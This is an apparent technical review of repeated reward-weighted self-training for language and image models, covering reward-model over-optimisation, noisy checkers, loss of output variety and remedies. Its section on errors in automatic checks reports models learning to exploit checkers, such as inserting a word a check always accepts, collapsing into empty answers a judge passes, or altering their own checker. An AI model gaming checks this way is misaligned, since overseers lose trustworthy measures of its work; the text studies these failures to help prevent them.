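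The reward model gives flawed answers 12 times the weight they would get from a correctly logged reward of 0.1. One round with that error does little harm, since the true average still rises from 0.59 to 0.62, but over 20 rounds the excess weight compounds to a factor of 12²⁰. With the correct reward, the first round would have cut the share of flawed answers from 0.1% to 0.02%, and the true average would have climbed towards 0.8.

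In theory, a single round with weights raised to the 20th power would do the same damage, but a fixed file of 1,000 answers would probably contain at most one or two flawed ones, so the network would have little to copy. Repeated sampling produces hundreds of flawed answers, in new variations, and may also produce other types of answer that the reward model has never scored.

### Measuring over-optimisation

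According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), optimising against a fixed reward model almost always raises the scores it gives, but the outputs improve by people's actual preferences only for a while and then often get worse, a pattern called over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called its output the gold score. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models, both by taking the highest-scoring of n samples and by policy-gradient training with PPO.

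They measured how far each policy had moved by d, the square root of its Kullback–Leibler distance from the starting model. That distance is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's answers, and its unit is the nat. The gold score followed two simple curves:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures the early gain and β the later loss. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but didn't over-optimise more.

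Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They reached this conclusion because noise in the scores can't explain the decline by itself. If a score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher scores would still raise the true reward, just by less than the scores suggest.

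Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the overoptimisation curve from reinforcement learning to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, such as direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth.

The original ReST experiments come closer to reward-weighted imitation. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) applied the method to translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, using a learned model of translation quality as the scorer. On German to English, plain imitation averaged 70.9 out of 100. One batch of new samples, filtered with four rising thresholds, raised this to 77.8, and a second batch raised it to 83.1. Human raters preferred every version of ReST to plain imitation, but they rated a single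 batch highest, even though further batches kept raising the reward model's score. Gulcehre and colleagues also found that the reward model generalised worse as the policy moved away from the original one.

How much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

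σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted distance in nats, M the number of comparisons, and p the chance that any given response suits the prompt at hand. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the trainer has no information about the rest. The most anyone can do is find the best of the roughly 2pM relevant ones, and the best of n normal draws exceeds the average by only about σ√(2 log n). If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by just 37%.

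One of their tests reweights 8,192 samples per prompt by the exponential of a learned score, which is the exact solution of reward-weighted imitation with exponential weights. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. The highest gold score rose with √log M about as the theory predicts, although plain log M fitted nearly as well in several settings. They recommend letting K grow in line with log M, but this doesn't give one safe distance for every method, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning covers far more distance than best-of-n for the same improvement.

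### Errors in automatic checks

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a rule-based checker with a language-model judge on 500 competition problems. The checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. In one case, it rejected 0.028672 when the expected answer was the equivalent fraction 448/15625. The judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

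*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and finds that their effect depends less on how common they are than on whether the model can learn to trigger them. To see why, suppose a check passes a share *a* of correct answers and a share *b* of wrong ones, at random. If each round scores new samples and keeps those that pass, it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *a*/*b*. With *a* = 90% and *b* = 30%, the odds triple every round. Random errors therefore slow learning but don't reverse it, as long as *a* exceeds *b*.

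Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so not all models tolerate reversed rewards this well.

Judging by the ratio a/b, accepting wrong answers also seems worse than rejecting right ones. Passing 40% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones gives a ratio of 4, while passing 90% and 60% gives only 1.5, even though the rates differ by 30 points in both cases. In code generation experiments with that same 30-point difference, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, 14.6 when most were false acceptances, and 20.8 without errors. The studies in the review mostly use policy gradients, so they test this reasoning only indirectly.

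Errors that a model can consistently trigger are far more dangerous. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built such errors into checks for arithmetic tasks. When the check accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. When adding the word worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the model stopped adding it. We would expect this last result with linear weights, because adding the word then earns an average reward of 0.5, while a correct answer earns 1.

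A trick that always passes a pass-or-fail filter doesn't necessarily come to dominate the samples. Suppose 10% of the samples are correct, 1% use the trick, and the rest fail. After one round of filtering and exact imitation, 91% are correct and 9% use the trick, and further rounds leave these shares unchanged. But if the filter also rejects a tenth of the correct answers at random, the trick's share reaches 45% after 20 rounds. On prompts that the model can't solve, only the trick passes, so a network that generalises may also use it on prompts it could have solved without it. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that models which can alter their own checker exploit it most readily when legitimate rewards are scarce.

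Real test suites contain errors too, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) aims to measure them for each task before training begins. The damage can be mild. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which faulty tests for short Python programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. Wrong programs that happened to pass did not become more common over 800 training steps. With a language-model judge, by contrast, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

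A checker's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it will work during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as the policy gets stronger, and that model-based checkers, though more accurate on a fixed set of answers, are easier to exploit. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy use a Qwen model. One of those models gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Exact reward-weighted imitation would gain nothing from random rewards, because their covariance with true quality is zero. Researchers still disagree about why the Qwen model improved with random rewards.

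### Retraining the reward model

The most direct remedy is to have people rate some of the new samples and retrain the reward model on their ratings. Over-optimisation makes flawed answers more common, so raters are more likely to find them. In the refund example, 1,000 samples from the starting model contain about one flawed answer, whereas 1,000 from round 7 contain about 50. If the reward model learns to score flawed answers at 0.1, the next round cuts their share from 5.0% to 0.7% and raises the true average from 0.74 to 0.78.

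Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model. Splitting a distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the stages' distances sum to d. Retraining does not change the loss from ordinary noise, which is part of α.

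Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a large reward model's "gold" scores in place of human judgements. In each round they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new small reward model and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it. After the first round, policies more than about 200 nats from the original model had negative gold scores. When each round's policy started from the original model, gold scores at those distances were positive by the fourth round. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every variant they tried.

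Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. When the training set was limited to the size of a single round, mixing old and new comparisons did only slightly better than using the newest ones alone. The advantage seems to come from more data rather than from keeping examples of old mistakes. In a real project, people would have to supply those extra labels every round.

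Wolf and colleagues also found that policies trained from the previous round's policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, even with newer reward models. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable approach, though it discards what the policy had learned. For self-sampling rounds, this suggests keeping the improved scorer and the good samples, but training a fresh copy of the starting model on those samples, as ReST-EM does.

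The same approach helps with other scorers. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) found that an agent began to exploit a fixed reward model, but exploited it much less when the reward model kept training on the agent's current output. The paper recommends adding a small amount of carefully chosen real data towards the end of training. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that researchers retrained on the tricks known to fool it. Its false acceptances fell from an average of 655 per training run to 42, and the collapses stopped. A new search still found tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

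### Ensembles, early stopping and distance penalties

An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that their errors differ. Suppose three models score the flawed refund answer at 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3, and all score the good answer at 0.8. The mean (0.7) and the minimum (0.3) both put the flawed answer below the good one. But if the three scores for the flawed answer are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, both rules rank it above the good one. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors in this way.

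In Wolf and colleagues' tests with small reward models, averaging the models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one. With larger reward models, averaging and taking the minimum both came close to matching pooling all the data. Judges can also make the same mistakes as each other. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that nine leading language-model judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

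Stopping early would solve the problem in the refund example if the trainer knew to stop at round 7. The trainer cannot identify the peak from the score, so a separate measurement is needed. Accurately rating about 110 answers from each of rounds 7 and 10 would reveal the fall from 0.74 to 0.68 at two standard errors. This takes far fewer ratings than rating every sample, but it requires ratings that are not used in training.

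With a distance penalty, the objective is the average score minus β times the policy's Kullback–Leibler distance from π₀. The best policy under this objective is proportional to π₀(y) exp(score/β), which is again the solution with exponential weights. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

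The effect of a distance penalty over several rounds depends on which model the distance is measured from. In the refund example, one round with β = 0.2 gives a true average of 0.69. If every round measures distance from the original model, repeating the round changes nothing. If each round measures distance from the latest model, four rounds at β = 0.2 are equivalent to one at β = 0.05, and the true average falls to 0.16. A penalty that keeps each round's change small can therefore still allow any amount of total movement over enough rounds.

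### Reliable checks and unreliable logs

A reliable check removes most of this problem within its domain. If wrong answers always score zero, they disappear in the first exact round and cannot return in later ones. The rule-based checker that accepted no wrong answers in 500 problems came close to this, which helps explain why repeated filtering works well in mathematics. It also rejected some correct answers, and in one comparison in the review, fixing those errors raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

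Even a perfect check can miss faults it doesn't test for. A flawed derivation that reaches the right answer by luck still matches the answer key. Proof-checking software such as Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement correctly translates the original problem. The chat company could test its password instructions by following them on a dummy account, which would show whether they work but not whether a customer could understand them.

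Logged rewards aren't always right either. A customer who has just been promised a refund may give five stars, then learn a week later that it isn't coming. If the file records 1.2 for an answer worth 0.1, offline training also favours that answer. One round with linear weights only doubles its share, from 0.1% to 0.2%, but weighting by exp(r/0.05) raises it to 91%. The company can correct a fixed file once it finds the mistake. If it keeps sampling, it also has to correct the scorer, or the next batch will contain new answers with the same inflated score.

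## How repeated rounds narrow and shift a model's behaviour

Correct scores prevent over-optimisation, but repeated rounds can still make a model drift in four ways its trainers didn't intend.

| Drift | Cause | Do more samples per prompt prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random loss of equally good answers | Each batch is a small sample of what the model could say | Yes |
| Concentration on the highest-scoring type | Small differences in reward compound over the rounds | No |
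| Loss of untested skills | Training on some prompts changes behaviour on others | No |
| Overfitting | The same few prompts return in every round | No, but more prompts help |

### Random loss of equally good answers

Suppose step-by-step instructions and a link to a video both earn five stars for a password question, and the model gives each answer half the time. The trainer keeps ten five-star answers, and the model learns to copy their proportions exactly. An even split happens only about a quarter of the time, so the shares may become 60% and 40%. The next round samples from these new shares, and because both answers earn the same rating, training does not push the shares back towards 50%.

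If the trainer keeps N answers, the chance that two answers from the model differ in type shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/N per round. With N = 10, ten rounds reduce that chance from 50% to about 17%. Eventually one type, determined by chance, disappears permanently. A network learns from thousands of prompts at once, so a general habit, such as preferring written instructions to videos, is learned from far more than ten samples and should drift more slowly.

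Sampling at a temperature below 1 also narrows the model's behaviour in each round, because it makes common answers more common. Singh and colleagues sampled their batches at a temperature of 0.7. If one token decides between two equally good answers with shares of 60% and 40%, one round at this temperature moves the shares to 64% and 36%, and five rounds move them to 92% and 8%, even with unlimited samples.

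### Concentration on the highest-scoring answers

Suppose one type of answer earns a reward of 0.81 and another earns 0.80. With the weight exp(r/0.1), the odds of the better type grow by about 10.5% per round. From equal shares, its share reaches 73% after ten exact rounds and 99.3% after fifty. By then the model rarely gives the other type, though it is nearly as good, and the average reward has risen by only 0.005.

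The theory of this process comes partly from work on image generators. Some image services show users several versions of a picture and let them choose one, and the chosen pictures end up in later training sets. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model a user who picks one of K samples with probability proportional to e^r. The next model trains only on the picks. If r* is the highest reward available from the starting model, they prove that

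E_{t+1}[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K) × Var_t[e^r]/e^(r*)

where t counts the rounds. The bound resembles the covariance identity for a single round, in which the gain was the variance divided by the mean. Since the average can't rise above e^(r*), the gains must die out, and so must the variance that produces them. In the limit every output earns the maximum reward.

However, a model can keep producing different outputs if they share the top reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the starting model gives some probability to such outputs, training converges to a model that produces only them, in their original proportions. The instructions and the video link would both remain. But the proof assumes unlimited samples and an exact fit, which excludes the random losses described above, and two real answers seldom have exactly the same score.

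Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, derive the same k-round formula for flow-matching models, which turn random noise into images by following a learned velocity field. They conclude that the model collapses onto the single image with the highest reward. This holds only if no other image ties for that reward.

One of their tests suggests that near-ties in reward do little to prevent collapse. They fine-tuned a generator of handwritten digits. The reward r was a classifier's probability that the digit was even minus its probability that it was odd, so any clear 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 should earn close to 1. With the weight exp(10r) and no penalty for moving away from the original model, the generator still collapsed. Tiny differences in the classifier's scores could explain this, as could sampling noise or training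 errors.

Ferbach and colleagues saw a milder form of this with a model that generated small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the average reward rose steadily over the rounds, but the class shares grew increasingly unequal. The classifier happened to be more confident about some classes than others, although the reward was not designed to favour any.

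When people rate a model's outputs, their preferences can change between rounds. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users' tastes shift a little each round towards the model's average output. If the model trains only on what users pick, almost any type of output can take over, provided that it starts with a large enough share and users' tastes start close enough to it. The final result therefore depends on where the model and its users began, and the users end up preferring what the model gives them.

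### Measurements of variety in language models

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, tracked the variety of models' answers over repeated rounds of training on mathematics, programming and general-knowledge problems. In the version closest to reward-weighted imitation, the latest model wrote 50 answers to each problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those with the correct final answer. They measured variety in Mistral 7B by the number of distinct word sequences, the difference in meaning between answers, and the share of distinct equations in mathematical solutions. All three measures fell over the rounds, among both correct and wrong answers. Accuracy on single attempts rose, then levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds.

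The exact theory doesn't predict this fall in variety among correct answers, because a fixed pass-or-fail filter leaves them in their existing proportions. Something the theory omits must have caused it. One possible cause is that Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.75.

Low temperature can't be the only cause, because Zeng, Huang and colleagues (*B-STaR*, 2024) found a similar fall at a temperature of 1. They trained Mistral 7B on competition mathematics for nine rounds, with 32 candidate solutions per problem. Under a filter that checked only the final answer, the share of distinct equations among correct solutions dropped sharply. They also counted the problems for which a set of samples contained at least a given number of different correct solutions, and this count rose at first and then declined. By the end, the chance of finding at least one correct solution had fallen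 close to that of a model fine-tuned on the original solutions.

Adding a second network that scored each step of a solution preserved the variety. Zeng and colleagues suggest that checking only final answers leads to uniform reasoning, while scoring steps favours several kinds of good solution. The second network is a learned reward model, so it brings back the risks described earlier. Their full method also adjusts the sampling temperature and the filter's threshold in every round, and with it the chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts kept rising.

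Whether a model's output appears to narrow depends on which kind of variety is measured. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares the stages of ordinary post-training, not repeated filtering, and finds that variety of meaning can fall while variety of wording stays level or increases. By contrast, *No Model Required* (2026) cites repeated fine-tuning experiments by Guo and colleagues in which variety of sentence structure fell fastest, with creative tasks the most vulnerable. The paper's own method filters each batch by an estimate of how unpredictable the text is, computed from the text alone. In a controlled test over several rounds, this worked better than filtering by the model's own probabilities.

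### Lost skills and overfitted prompts

A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on password questions can also change how it writes poetry, and a batch of only password questions has no examples that would prevent this. In the exact theory this can't happen, because every prompt is a separate problem.

Meta ran into this problem with its Llama 2 chat models. It trained the early versions by rejection sampling, which works like RAFT, using a reward model to score the samples. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the third version, trained only on samples from the second, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. In later rounds, Meta added the best samples from all previous rounds. The evidence is qualitative, and a biased reward model could have contributed, so the case is more useful as an example of forgetting than as a measurement of it.

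Wu and colleagues tested forgetting more systematically by training on school mathematics problems and testing on algebra problems from a harder competition set. Repeated fine-tuning on correct answers substantially reduced accuracy on the algebra problems. Repeated direct preference optimisation, which also uses the wrong answers, increased accuracy, but mainly on the easier problems, and the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened.

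Overfitting shows up instead as lower scores on new problems similar to the training problems. Singh and colleagues suspect that it caused the second-round decline in programming described earlier, because there were only 2,342 training problems. The model's score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, also fell. Chance may also have played a part. In another experiment, a model trained on 4,000 mathematics questions scored slightly lower than one trained on 2,000, which they take as a sign of variation between training runs.

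### Restarting from the base model

Training a fresh copy of the base model each round, as in ReST-EM, keeps side effects on other skills from building up in the parameters. Singh and colleagues compared this with continuing from the latest model on programming. Both methods performed similarly on the task used for training, but restarting from the base model did substantially better on HumanEval.

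Restarting can't bring back answers that are missing from the batch. If the network fits the batch exactly, it learns the same proportions wherever it starts, so restarting doesn't reduce random loss or concentration. Restarting every round also didn't prevent the later decline in programming.

Restarting from the base model each round means relearning everything, and Zeng and colleagues argue that this doesn't scale to large datasets, especially when new data keep arriving. A compromise is to restart only once. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that sampling from successive models is far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the first. Its procedure collects the best samples from these models, then trains the starting model on them, with added safeguards against forgetting.

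Developers still use versions of this approach. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical agents, a model trained by reinforcement learning writes four candidate solutions per question. Filtering leaves about a million examples, which are used to train a fresh copy of the pretrained model before a second stage of reinforcement learning. One filter favours questions on which the candidates agree, which makes lucky guesses less likely to enter the data but could also narrow it.

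### Keeping older samples and original data

Pooling the samples from all rounds makes each new batch a smaller part of the training data, so chance has less effect. Mixing in original data reintroduces answers that later models have lost. The next table uses the earlier example of two equally good password answers, with ten new or mixed examples per round. It shows the chance that two answers differ in type, as a percentage of its starting value.

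| Rounds | Latest batch only | All batches pooled | One example in ten from original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 87% | 77% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% | 71% |
| 10 | 35% | 85% | 65% |
| Eventually | 0% | 84% | 63% |

Both remedies slow improvement when the older answers are worse. Suppose 10% of the original model's answers have a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0.5. Each round combines original data with new samples, weighted linearly by reward, in batches large enough to ignore noise.

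| Original data in each batch | Long-run share of the better answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.91 |
| 25% | 57% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.63 |
| All | 10% | 0.55 |

A trainer can reduce this drawback by filtering the old data before reusing it, as Meta did when it kept only the best earlier samples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes another precaution, in which Meta usually sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the best model of the previous round, or from whichever version was best at a particular skill. Meta also added synthetic examples aimed at specific skills.

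Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing reference data with the curated samples can limit how far a model drifts, however many rounds follow. The reference data can be real data or samples from the starting model, and training begins at the reference distribution. Let λ be the ratio of curated samples to reference data, and K the number of samples from which each curated one is chosen. If λ < 1/(K − 1), the Kullback–Leibler distance from the reference never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). With four pictures to choose from and one curated sample for every five reference examples, this bound is 0.92 nats.

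The average of e^r also stays above its value under the reference by at least λ/(1 + λ)³ times the one-round gain guaranteed without mixing. This factor is at most about 0.15, so the theorem guarantees only a small improvement, though the actual one may be larger. In their experiment with photographs, Ferbach and colleagues used two reference images for every curated one. The class shares stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

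Wei and colleagues also prove that, with enough reference data, the process has one stable outcome, regardless of where the model and its users began. This may take a lot of reference data. Their bound on how strongly one round responds to a change in the model depends on how sharply users choose between outputs. At a moderate sharpness (τ = 1 in their formula), the bound guarantees stability only if curated samples make up less than 1% of the training data, even when users' tastes are fixed. Such bounds are often much stricter than necessary in practice.

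Including original data in training can't correct the effects of a bad scorer. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data does not protect an image generator when attackers manipulate which samples enter training.

### Penalising distance

A distance penalty measured from the original model can limit concentration as well as exploitation of the scorer. Fan and colleagues use the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Computing it directly is impractical for their models, so they prove an upper bound:

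W₂² ≤ e^(2L) × the average squared difference between the two models' velocities

The average covers the whole path from noise to image, and L limits how quickly the reference model's velocity can change from one point to another. The trainer can estimate the velocity difference from samples and add it to the loss. The factor e^(2L) can make the bound very loose, since it's about 400 when L = 3.

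With this penalty and weights exp(τr), the probability of an image x after N rounds is proportional to

q(x) exp(τN r(x) − β Σ Dₙ(x))

where q is the starting distribution, Dₙ(x) is the velocity difference for image x in round n, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Both terms in the exponent can grow with the number of rounds. Variety survives only if the penalty adjusts until it offsets the differences in reward, and the formula alone doesn't show that it will.

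Fan and colleagues therefore also tested it on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, using the prompt "a cat in the sky". The reward was a score from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text. They measured variety as the average distance between CLIP's numerical summaries of the images. Before training, the generator scored 28.69 for matching the prompt and 4.78 for variety.

| Method | Match, no penalty | Match, penalty | Variety, no penalty | Variety, penalty |
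|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 33.63 | 35.46 | 3.47 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 30.88 | 2.05 | 2.81 |
| ReFT, a related method | 29.32 | 32.03 | 3.26 | 3.63 |

Here the penalty improved both measures for every method, so staying near the original model doesn't always lower the reward. These results are averages over 64 images, though, and the same scorer produced both the reward and the test result. On a task that rewarded images for being easy to compress, stronger penalties kept the model closer to its starting point but lowered the final reward, which is the usual trade-off.

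### When drift stays small

A few rounds don't necessarily do much damage. Singh and colleagues tested their models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks, and found no major loss on any of them. The model trained on mathematics beat the base model when both wrote out their reasoning.

That model's answers also remained varied enough for voting to help. Its accuracy was about 42% with a single answer and 48.8% when it answered each mathematics question 64 times and the most common answer counted. The base model scored 44.0% under the same voting procedure. Voting could not have improved the model's accuracy if its answers to each question had become identical.

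Singh and colleagues ran at most three rounds on mathematics and restarted from the base model each time. Zeng and colleagues ran nine rounds on a different model without restarting, and saw the chance of finding a correct solution rise and then fall. Because the studies differ in these ways, they don't establish how many rounds are safe. A trainer could watch the number of different correct solutions, which in Zeng and colleagues' measurements began to fall while accuracy on single attempts was still improving.
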